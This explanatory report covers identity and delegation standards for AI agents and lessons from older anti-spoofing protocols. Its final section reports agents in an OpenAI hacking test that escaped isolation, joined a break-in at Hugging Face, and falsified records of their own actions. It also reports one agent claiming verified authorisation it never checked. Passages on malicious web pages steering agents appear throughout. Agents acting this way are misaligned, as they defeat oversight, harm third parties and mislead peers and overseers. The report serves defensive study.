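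A principal and an agent are especially hard to tell apart when they share a computer. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how a company could distinguish an engineer's actions in Amazon's cloud from those of an agent on the engineer's laptop. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex pass a session number to the programs they start. A login service can copy this information into its token, and Amazon's activity log then records which agent acted and in which session. Steele assumes that agents generally don't hide what they are, so the method should help a company trace an honest agent's mistakes, but the information in a signed token is only as reliable as the software that supplied it.

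### Two names in one token

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows instructions on a web page and exports a customer list at two in the morning. The agent uses an employee's token, so every log shows the employee doing the export.

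An extension to OAuth that predates today's agents can prevent this confusion. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, distinguish impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the receiver can't tell the agent from the person. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows whom it represents. For the glove order, delegation would work like this:

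1. The purchasing agent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one that represents the manager and one that represents itself.
2. The server checks both. The manager's token can include a "may_act" field that names the agent allowed to act for the manager.
3. The server issues a new token with the manager as its subject and the purchasing agent as its actor. It can restrict the token to one recipient, certain permissions and a short lifetime, such as a minute.
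4. The payment agent checks this token and applies its own rules.

If the agent sends only the manager's token, the result is impersonation. Even if the agent also sends its own token, the server may issue one that names only the manager.

The authorisation server is the main point of failure, since an intruder who controls it can issue tokens in anyone's name. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't check who is asking, a thief can trade one stolen token for others. The new token may itself be a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend methods that make the sender prove it holds a matching private key. They also point to a newer OAuth extension that can express detailed permissions. The usual short labels, such as "orders", can't express a limit of 1,500 euros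 and a list of approved suppliers.

Longer chains cause more trouble. If the purchasing agent hands the order to a helper, the helper can exchange the token for one that lists the helper as the current actor and the purchasing agent as an earlier one. But Jones and colleagues require the receiver to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, with earlier actors treated as background information. So if an order passed through an agent the clinic distrusts, the payment agent can't use this record to reject it.

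In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating an actor chain, and they propose six ways to do it. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a consistent format for the actor field.

### Identity for a running program

Token exchange needs evidence of the agent's identity before it can name the agent as an actor. Inside a company, this evidence can come from SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). SPIFFE is an open specification for identifying workloads, which are running pieces of software. A workload asks a service on its own machine for a credential. In a typical set-up, that service compares facts such as the workload's container and user account with entries that administrators registered in advance.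 If they match, the company's identity server issues a short-lived certificate or token in the workload's name, and any service that trusts that server can check it.

To pass as the clinic's purchasing agent, a forger would have to run code in the place registered for that agent, steal its current credential or take over the identity server. Any of these is much harder than copying a name. The system also removes the need to keep a permanent password in a configuration file, which Fisher and Galluzzo describe as a common way for credentials to leak.

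SPIFFE identifies the program but not whom it acts for. If one process serves several clinics, all of them share its identity unless the developer separates them. An agent that has accepted a malicious instruction keeps its valid credential, because it is still the registered program running in the registered place.

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group is extending this approach to software that works across several systems. As a starting point for agents, it has adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The July version, on the IETF (2026) website, describes how to combine WIMSE, OAuth and other existing standards, without defining a new protocol. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, the first version gave each agent exactly one WIMSE identifier, which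 could be a SPIFFE name, and rejected permanent keys. That title overstates the draft's status, because in March it was still only its authors' proposal.

### Credentials an agent carries between organisations

The Agent Network Protocol uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), each of which comes with a public document that lists the owner's keys. A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement about the holder of a DID, for example that it passed a certain test. Both are World Wide Web Consortium standards.

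*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that applies them to agents. The person or company that creates an agent registers the agent's DID on the Ethereum blockchain with two keys. One key controls the record, and the agent uses the other for everyday signatures, so a thief who steals the everyday key can't take over the identity permanently.

In the design, issuers then examine the agent and sign credentials. They confirm who created it, look for a watermark in its text to identify the model, make trial calls to its tools and run standard benchmarks. Even a genuine watermark shows only which model answered the issuer's question, and the operator could switch models afterwards.

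When two agents meet, the checker sends a nonce, and the other agent signs it together with its credentials. The checker looks up the public key, verifies the signatures, and checks that the credentials belong to this agent, haven't expired and come from issuers on its own list. It then sets a small task, such as summarising a text, reporting the date and computing a checksum of the text. Finally, the two agents compare checksums of their conversation history to find out whether either has lost part of it.

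Xu and colleagues measured the following on a test version of Ethereum:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Registering one agent | 15.37 seconds and about $0.88 |
| Checking identity | About 6.5 seconds |
| Small task | About the same as the identity check |
| Comparing histories | Under 1 second |
| Whole check, with 1 to 50 pairs of agents at once | About 13.5 seconds |

The time per check stayed level as the number of pairs rose, and the system went from 0.07 to 3.25 completed checks a second. Waiting for the blockchain took up most of the identity check, and waiting for the language model took up most of the small task. A delay of 13.5 seconds is acceptable before a long job but not before every message. Xu and colleagues set out to manage the identities of millions of agents, but the test covered only 50 pairs. The timings also leave out the issuers' examinations, which could take much longer.

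Xu and colleagues also offer a security proof, but it assumes that the agent's creator and the issuers are honest. They argue that an agent could pass with a different conversation history only by forging a signature or by finding two histories with the same checksum. But a dishonest agent can also use its own key to sign the checksum of a transcript that its model is no longer using. The check is good at finding accidental memory loss in an honest agent, which is also the use that Xu and colleagues describe.

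### Signed payment mandates

The designs so far identify the parties and leave the details of the purchase to other rules. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, puts those details into signed statements called mandates. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, describe three kinds:

- A cart mandate covers a purchase that the user approves on the spot. The merchant signs the exact items and price, and the user then signs as well.
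- An intent mandate covers a purchase the agent will make later. The agent drafts the limits, such as a product category, a budget and an expiry time, and adds a summary of what it understood the user to want. The user signs this in advance.
- A payment mandate goes to the payment network and the card issuer. It includes a fingerprint of the cart or intent mandate and shows whether the user was present.

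The user therefore issues the authority, the shopping agent carries it, and the merchant and the payment companies check it. If the clinic's manager had signed an intent mandate for gloves at up to 1,500 euros, an order for 1,800 euros would fail without anyone looking up the agent's limit elsewhere.

Mandates are most vulnerable at the moment of signing. A manager who approves an inaccurate summary, or signs on a device that an intruder controls, still produces a valid mandate. The agent can also choose badly within its limits. If the mandate allows any glove supplier, a malicious web page could steer the agent to a dishonest one that charges 1,499 euros. Narrower mandates reduce this risk but require the user to step in more often, as AP2 already does when something like the shipping cost changes.

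### Proof of what software is running

Hardware attestation lets a checker verify the software behind a particular instance of an agent. As a machine loads its software, a protected part of its processor computes a checksum of that software. When the checker sends a nonce, the processor signs the nonce and the checksum with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The checker then compares the checksum with that of an approved version. The manufacturer is the issuer, and the machine that runs the agent is the holder.

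Unlike a signed agent card, such a proof could reveal that an operator has quietly replaced an agent's program. If the checksum also covers the model's weights, the proof could reveal a change of model. But many agents send their text to a model on another company's servers, and a proof from the agent's own machine wouldn't cover that model.

Attestation fails if someone extracts the processor's key or if the approved software has a flaw. It also has a gap specific to language models, because their behaviour depends on the text they read after they start. An agent that reads a malicious web page runs the same program as before, so its checksum doesn't change.

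### From proposals to standards

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an identifier. Others could use it to find information about the system, including safety certificates and whom to contact after an incident. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focuses on whom the agent acts for, and suggests extending OAuth so that a person could delegate limited, traceable authority to an agent. South was also lead author of an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. According to Darinor, that paper's main recommendation is to replace impersonation with delegated authority.

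NIST took up the subject in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Fisher and Galluzzo drew on these responses in an August post, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

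*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on how to trace what agents do across several services. The organisers declined the request in July, but the session took place at the November meeting. The agenda included privacy, examples of use and the scope of a possible working group.

These efforts have very different standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates it. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussion in a working group doesn't make a proposal a standard.

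| Work | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | IETF Proposed Standard |
| Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials | World Wide Web Consortium standards |
| SPIFFE | Open specification, outside the IETF |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Industry specification |
| WIMSE draft on agents | Draft adopted by a working group |
| Prasad and colleagues' and McGuinness's rules for delegation | Drafts by individuals |
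| AUDIT | Proposal for a working group |
| NIST's agent identity project | Concept paper in draft, with follow-up posts |
| AgentDID | Research prototype |

A company can therefore use existing standards to name both an agent and its principal in one token. But it lacks an agreed way to check a long chain of agents, especially one that crosses into another company.

### Tracking the person behind the agent

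A credential that an agent uses everywhere can also reveal private information about its user. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that receives these instructions learns much more than one that only sees a visitor look at fares. If several services see the same identifier, they can combine what each knows about the user.

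Some of the designs would make it easier to track users. An AgentDID identifier stays the same across services and sits on a public blockchain. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work. Huang and Huang say an AP2 cart mandate can include the phone's serial number and location.

A service often needs proof of permission more than a name. Jones and colleagues allow a token to refer to an anonymous or pseudonymous user, and some of Prasad and colleagues' formats reveal only part of the delegation chain. An issuer could also give the user a different pseudonym at each service. An airline would know that someone had authorised a booking, but only the issuer could connect it with the same person's bookings elsewhere.

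This protects users from the services but not from the issuer. It also slows investigations, because the victim of a fraudulent booking would need the issuer's help to find out who was responsible. And a pseudonym gives little protection if the user's agent mentions the medical condition and the interview in the request.

### Who gets to issue credentials

Whoever issues credentials can also refuse them, and a shop that can reliably identify agents can turn away the ones it doesn't like. Services may want this control for commercial reasons. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and never sees an advertisement threatens some businesses.

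Supporters of decentralised identifiers answer that nobody needs permission to create one. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a working-group draft, offers a more limited version of this freedom. It lets software identify itself by a web address that leads to its details, so its developer doesn't have to register with every login service beforehand.

Both methods make it easier to get a name, but others have little reason to trust a name with no record behind it. In AgentDID, each checker still keeps a list of issuers it accepts. If most checkers choose the same few issuers, those issuers become the gatekeepers. Alternatively, each organisation can judge the other's credentials for itself. An IETF (2026) draft on delegation between organisations, published in August, describes how hard this is when the two have no prior agreement. The receiving organisation has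 to evaluate authority issued under the other's rules, and may be unable to verify that each agent in the chain passed on no more authority than it received.

### Withdrawing authority

A manager who dismisses an agent wants its authority to end everywhere at once. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this because, as Jones and colleagues explain, cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens the server has already issued from it. AgentDID's checkers look at expiry dates, but Xu and colleagues describe no step for checking whether an issuer has withdrawn a credential early.

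The usual way to limit how long an agent can keep acting after its dismissal is to make its credentials expire quickly. If tokens last a minute instead of an hour, a dismissed agent can act for up to a minute instead of an hour. Shorter lifetimes also create more traffic, because agents must renew their tokens more often. Ten thousand agents make about 3 requests a second if they renew hourly and about 167 if they renew every minute.

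Chains of tokens can lengthen the delay before a withdrawal of authority takes effect. Suppose the purchasing agent has just received a one-minute token when the manager withdraws the agent's authority. Just before the token expires, the agent could exchange it for a helper's token that lasts another minute, so the helper could act until almost two minutes after the withdrawal. A server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from, but the standard leaves that to each server.

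### Agents that present no credential

None of these designs helps with an agent that logs in as its user. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) explains that an agent working in a customer's browser can send the same cookies and device details as the customer. Fisher and Galluzzo see the same problem with consumer agents, because a company has little control over how customers identify their agents. The FIDO Alliance, which develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

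A service that refused every request without an agent credential would also turn away ordinary customers. Loosemore recommends treating a login as evidence that someone controls the account, without assuming that a person is at the keyboard. The service should limit what any request can do, with spending caps, receipts, ways to undo a transaction and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible.

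Confirmations work only if people read them. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that users who receive too many requests start approving them automatically, as some already do with login prompts on their phones. The clinic could require confirmation only for the riskiest step, the first payment to any new bank account, and hold that payment until the manager approves it on a device that the agent can't use.

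## What older protocols teach about spoofing

Companies have only recently started using signed cards and delegated tokens with agents, so there is little evidence on how well these work in practice. Engineers have dealt with forged senders for much longer in computer networks, email, telephone calls and websites. Some of their defenses are old enough that researchers have measured how widely they were adopted and how often forgers still get through.

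### A reply without a name

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers prove their identities to each other over an insecure network. It uses public and private keys to encrypt messages rather than sign them, so anyone can write a message that only the intended party can read. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent uses the protocol to open a session with the payment agent, and each already has the other's public key:

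1. The purchasing agent sends its name and a new nonce, encrypted for the payment agent.
2. The payment agent sends back that nonce with one of its own, encrypted for the purchasing agent.
3. The purchasing agent sends back the second nonce, encrypted for the payment agent.

Each agent has returned a number that it apparently needed its private key to read, so the exchange seems to identify both. Nobody published the flaw in this reasoning for 17 years. Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes an attack by a legitimate user of the network with a valid key.

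In the clinic's case, the attacker could be a supplier's dishonest sales agent. The purchasing agent opens an ordinary session with it. The sales agent decrypts the first message, re-encrypts the contents for the payment agent, and sends them on under the purchasing agent's name. The payment agent replies with both nonces, encrypted for the purchasing agent. The sales agent can't read this reply, but it can forward it to the purchasing agent, which is waiting for a reply in this form. The purchasing agent decrypts it and sends the second nonce to the sales agent. The sales agent then sends that nonce to the payment agent, which accepts the session as one with the purchasing agent.

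The attack works without breaking the encryption or stealing a key because nothing in the second message shows who wrote it. Lowe's repair adds the responder's name to the encrypted part. The purchasing agent would then find the payment agent's name in a reply that supposedly came from the sales agent, and would stop. The sales agent can't change the name because it can't decrypt the message.

Lowe found the attack with software that searches the possible message sequences in a small system, including those in which an intruder intercepts, replays or invents messages. An earlier published proof had wrongly concluded that the protocol was secure. The software found no attack on the repaired version, and Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would also work on the small one. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that these checks treat encryption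 as perfect because they look for attacks that bypass it. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved that the repaired protocol also resists active attackers when it uses real encryption methods that have their own security proofs.

Researchers adopted the correction and now call the corrected version the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol. But similar mistakes continued elsewhere. A University of Edinburgh lecture lists published attacks on the network login system Kerberos and on single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several websites.

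Developers can apply Lowe's repair directly to agents. A signed message should name its recipient and the exchange it belongs to, because an agent will often deal with malicious strangers that have valid keys. HTTP message signatures let the sender sign the recipient's web address, which meets part of this requirement.

Lowe's proof is harder to apply to language-model agents, because it assumes that honest computers send only the three kinds of message in the protocol, while an agent can respond to almost any text. A dishonest peer might succeed just by asking the agent to decrypt or sign something, without a clever sequence of messages. The software that holds the key therefore needs fixed rules about what it will decrypt or sign, which the model can't override.

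### Email's two sender addresses

Email still runs on a design from the 1980s, in which each message has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address during delivery, and the reader sees the one in the "From" line. The sender's software fills in both, and the original design had no way to check them. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, describe three optional additions:

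- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the envelope address against this list, so the "From" line can still be false.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message body and some of the headers, including the "From" line. If a message has no signature, the receiver can't tell whether it is a forgery or the sender just doesn't use DKIM.
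- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the receiving server checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: deliver them anyway ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). The owner can ask for reports on failures too.

A policy of "none" gives the recipient no protection, so surveys distinguish between domains that publish a DMARC record and those that enforce it. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) covers the top million domains in July 2026. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) reports a scan by Palisade, an email-security company Chenard runs.

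| Domains and date | Publish DMARC | Share of publishers that enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100,000, April 2025 | 56% | 47% |
| Top million, July 2026 | 46% | 47% |
| 99,300 of the top 100,000, August 2026 | 58% | 64% |

The last figure is higher partly because the surveys define enforcement differently. Länge and colleagues counted only domains whose policy covers every message and every subdomain, since a forger can otherwise invent a subdomain such as billing.support.example.com. Chenard appears to count any domain with a policy of quarantine or rejection.

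Before 2019, surveys found DMARC records on fewer than 5% of domains. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring them from anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to their users, and Microsoft followed in 2025. But a policy of "none" meets the requirement. Berezin finds that the rule led many more domains to publish records without raising the share that enforce them. The most common record, found on 58,064 domains, sets the policy to "none" and lists no address for reports.

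Domain owners have some reason to be cautious, because a strict policy blocks genuine mail if they have set up SPF or DKIM incorrectly. Länge and colleagues recommend starting with a "none" policy while collecting reports, fixing any errors, and then moving to "reject". In April 2025, 19,625 domains were at that starting point, and by December only about 11% of them had moved to quarantining or rejecting all failing mail while still collecting reports.

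A DMARC pass shows that a message came from a server the domain's owner had authorised, or that it has a valid signature from the domain. It doesn't show which person or agent wrote the message, so mail that an intruder sends from a stolen account will pass. Mail from a fraudster will also pass if they register a domain that looks like a supplier's and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC properly.

Agents could use something like DMARC's published policy. Signing an agent card is optional, so a client can't tell from a missing signature whether a card is forged, just as a mail server can't tell whether a message without a DKIM signature is forged. If a provider announced through a trusted channel that it signs all its cards, clients could safely reject any unsigned card in its name.

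Quarantine protects agents less well than people. A person can usually look at a suspicious message in a spam folder without doing what it asks, but an agent that opens the message to judge it may treat the attacker's text as an instruction. An authentication pass also gives an agent less assurance than it gives a person. The supplier's genuine email could quote a web page that someone else has tampered with, and the agent might follow the instructions in the quotation.

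### Signed calls with false numbers

Caller ID had a similar weakness, because callers could supply a false number and the recipient's phone would display it. Changing the number is sometimes legitimate, as when a business wants to show its main line. STIR/SHAKEN, the signing scheme for calls in the United States, therefore checks whether the caller has a right to the number.

The phone company that puts the call onto the network signs a short record. It contains the calling number and a level, A, B or C, for how much the company knows about the caller. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the level when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal by the US communications regulator, sets out what each level means. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives figures from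 hundreds of phone companies that use its software:

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

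Congress set a deadline of June 2021 for phone companies to adopt the scheme. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded and up from 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). Many calls lose their signatures on the way because the scheme works only on internet-based networks. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) explains that a single stretch of older equipment along the route strips out the signature. TNS (2026), which also sells call-protection services, reports that the seven largest US carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange with other carriers, while smaller ones sign about 20%.

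The levels contain some information, since robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, twice the rate at level A. But if TransNexus's percentages all describe the same calls, about 3.5% of those that arrived without a level were robocalls, which is close to the average. The recipient's phone company could therefore learn very little from the lack of a signature.

Level A also didn't help identify the companies with the highest share of robocalls. The ten worst gave it to 71% of the calls they signed, about the same as the share among all calls that arrived with one of the three levels.

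A robocall can correctly carry level A, because the level concerns the right to use a number and a nuisance caller may have rented one legitimately. Calls with faked numbers are better evidence of false signing. TNS found level A on 17% of confirmed faked-number calls. The FCC, which relies largely on industry data for such figures, cites a bankers' association study of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers. More than half had level A or B.

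In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 calls with faked numbers that played an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The cryptography worked, and the signatures correctly identified Lingo as the company that vouched for the calls.

The scheme gives phone companies little reason to be strict. They earn money from the calls they carry, as one company told the FCC, and the technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number. As far as the FCC knew, the scheme's governing body had never suspended or removed an organisation that issues signing certificates.

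In May 2026, the FCC proposed tighter rules under which a phone company could verify a customer's link to a number if it had assigned the number itself, or if it saw a certificate that traces back to the company that did. Every phone company would also have to investigate the companies it accepts calls from. This might have a large effect, since one call-monitoring firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed.

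Graded levels could be useful for agents. The company that runs the clinic's purchasing agent might state whether it had verified which clinic the agent was working for or was only passing on a request. The receiver would still have to consider what the company would lose if that statement was wrong, because a company that charges for each request has the same incentive as a phone company paid for each call. A signature can also be lost when one agent summarises another's message for a third, because it no longer matches the text.

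The FCC can exclude voice providers from the phone network because phone companies may accept calls only from those in its database, which listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. This power has no obvious equivalent for agents, because anyone in any country can start an agent and create a key for it without registering.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

A web browser uses certificates to tell a real website from an imitation. It comes with a list of certificate authorities, the organisations it trusts to issue them. In 2011, an attacker who controlled any authority on the list could obtain a valid certificate for almost any website, even one whose owner had never dealt with that authority.

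DigiNotar was a Dutch authority on those lists. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, traces of an intrusion dated back to 17 June 2011, and the intruder issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. One covered google.com and its subdomains. The security company Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, reports that someone used this certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

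At the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the breach. The Google certificate became public knowledge only at the end of August, and DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of the 29th, as Fox-IT's *Interim Report* records. Revoking the rest was harder because DigiNotar didn't know which certificates it had issued. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* notes that parts of the logs on some servers were missing. Browser makers stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including the genuine ones on Dutch government websites. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar for failing to report the attack promptly to its customers or the authorities. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

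Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google developed after the breach, puts the record of certificates outside the authority's control. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs run by other organisations. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to include it, and browsers reject certificates that lack these promises. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

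The logs are designed so that anyone can check their contents without trusting the operator. A log combines the checksums of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single checksum covers everything. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator only has to supply about 30 of these checksums. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so an operator can't quietly delete an entry the way DigiNotar's intruder could.

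Chrome and Safari have required this for newly issued certificates since 2018, and Firefox since 2025. The requirement covers authorities that browsers trust by default, so a company that issues certificates only for its own internal systems does not have to follow it.

With Certificate Transparency, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either record the false Google certificate in a public log, where Google could find it, or use a certificate that browsers rejected. But the logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and somebody has to watch them to find it. They also don't help when a thief copies a genuine website's private key, because the thief needs no new certificate.

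Public logs could protect agents against a dishonest or compromised issuer in the same way. The clinic could watch for any credential in its purchasing agent's name that it hadn't requested. Logging every short-lived token would be impractical, since 10,000 agents that renew theirs once a minute would add 14.4 million entries a day. A log of issuers' keys and long-lasting credentials would be much smaller, but anyone could still use it to learn which organisations use which agents.

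Browsers also confine every page, including those from trusted sites, so a certificate identifies a website without giving it power over the visitor's computer. An agent's model has no such barrier between an authenticated page and the instructions from the agent's owner, so something outside the model has to limit what the page can make it do.

### When only some senders sign

A receiver can safely refuse unsigned messages only when nearly all honest senders sign. A phone company that blocked every unsigned call in August 2026 would have lost about 45% of its calls, the great majority of which were not robocalls. But as long as receivers accept unsigned messages, forgers can leave out the signature, and honest senders gain less from adding one.

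Certificate Transparency was widely adopted because a few browser makers could require it. Website owners have little use for a certificate that Chrome rejects, so certificate authorities had to comply. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have similar power over email, but they asked domain owners only to publish a DMARC record, without requiring an enforcement policy, and many did no more than that.

The clinic can avoid the problem among its own agents by making the purchasing agent sign every order and the payment agent refuse any order without a valid signature. With outside agents, it could remember which ones have signed before and reject unsigned messages from them later, but this has the same weakness as trust on first use.

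A large agent registry could do more by refusing to list unsigned cards, provided it also checked that each signing key belongs to the named provider.

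## Agents that signed their own messages in July 2026

In July 2026, a group of AI agents began signing messages to one another without a registry, apparently without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents with ExploitGym and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Around 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

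*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how these agents identified one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

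### Names on the board

Each agent chose its own name and signed its messages with it, and the board did not check these names. Many agents named themselves after their tasks. The one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. Another agent with the same task arrived about ten hours later and gave its name a different ending so that peers could tell the two apart. Other names differed by a single letter, such as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, whose shared number probably identified the agents' task.

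A mistaken name could have practical effects because agents gave one another orders, using GO, HOLD and VETO to start, pause or block work on shared resources. In one case, an agent found that someone had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, and it could only guess that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

Even so, the names were reliable most of the time. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of 100 randomly sampled messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and linked six more to an agent. This made them more confident that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout, although agents sometimes mistook one peer for another. The agents mostly wanted to help one another, so they had little reason to impersonate a peer. The names might have been less reliable in a group with competing interests.

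Writing style would have been a poor substitute for names, because about 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased OpenAI model.

Agents could lose track of their own messages when their containers reset to an earlier state. These occasional resets erased the agents' recent memories but left their messages on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. It couldn't have ruled out an impostor from the name alone.

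### The first key

Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent told the board that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered something it hadn't intended. A different agent worried that a peer might be impersonating others on purpose, since "names can be posted by anyone".

An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of the group's work that day, then posted a public key under its name. It also posted a signed message saying that future GO messages would need a signature, and gave as the reason a case of spoofing labelled 0723. If 0723 is a time, CDA23 responded within about ten minutes, because its key first appears on the board at 07:33.

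CDA23 used Ed25519, a standard signature algorithm, and put each signature at the end of the message it covered. Other agents soon copied the idea. One created its own key pair after seeing CDA23's messages, and planned to use it only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements. It had to deal with incompatible versions of its cryptography software before it could sign anything. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that posted keys, all within about two and a quarter hours:

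| When the key first appeared, 13 July (UTC) | New keys | Messages signed with those keys by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 07:33 to 07:59 | 5 | 185 |
| 08:00 to 08:59 | 9 | 181 |
| 09:00 to 09:59 | 5 | 63 |
| 10:00 or later | 0 | 0 |

CDA23 signed 90 of the 429 messages, more than any other agent. The five busiest signers signed 61% of them, and three agents signed only one message each.

The 429 signed messages are 0.7% of the 63,363 messages, not counting files, that Wijk and colleagues identified on the board. This percentage understates how common signing was, because most of those messages came before anyone had posted a key. At least some signers also never meant to sign everything. The share of GO, HOLD and VETO messages after 07:33 that were signed would be a better measure of whether agents followed CDA23's rule, but Wijk and colleagues don't report it.

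Signing continued after the study period. A later group of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the practice and posted many more signed messages.

### Who checked

Some agents verified the signatures. One checked CDA23's first signed message and then two more that soon followed, a question and a plan asking some agents to hold. At around 08:00 it announced that the signatures were valid, gave its approval and said it would hold, treating authentication and authorisation as separate matters.

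Another agent received a message that seemed to come from a peer called FRESHX. It considered whether to verify the signature, noted that FRESHX appeared to have signed the message, and ran a script without checking. It then told the board that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. An unchecked signature is no better evidence of who sent a message than a typed name, because anyone can add text that looks like a signature. The announcement could also have misled peers into thinking that the agent had verified it.

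The evidence for this second case is not fully clear, because Wijk and colleagues paraphrased this passage of the agents' reasoning and marked a part just before the decision to run the script as unknown. OpenAI had limited how much of the reasoning they could quote. The transcripts show that some agents checked and at least one probably didn't, but not how common either was.

Each agent had to remember to check signatures and then choose to do it. Software that removed messages with invalid signatures before they reached the model would have taken that choice away.

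### What trust on first use protected

The agents relied on trust on first use because, as Wijk and colleagues note, a key was backed only by the name its owner had claimed. The method could have prevented the accident that led to it, because an agent that posted under CDA23's name by mistake would not have had CDA23's private key, and anyone who checked would have rejected the message. It would also have stopped a deliberate impostor, as long as the impostor arrived after CDA23 had posted its key.

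The key linked the messages CDA23 signed from 07:33 onwards, but didn't show that their author was the agent that had used the name earlier. If another agent had posted a key as CDA23 first, it could have taken over the coordinator's reputation. Every agent that hadn't yet posted a key was exposed to the same risk.

The board had one advantage over the usual form of trust on first use. With SSH, each user stores the keys privately, so an attacker can give one person a false key without the others noticing. On the board, all the agents could read the same posts, so any of them could have spotted a second key under CDA23's name. But this advantage depended on the old posts staying intact. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages and found no attempt that succeeded, though they can't rule it out.

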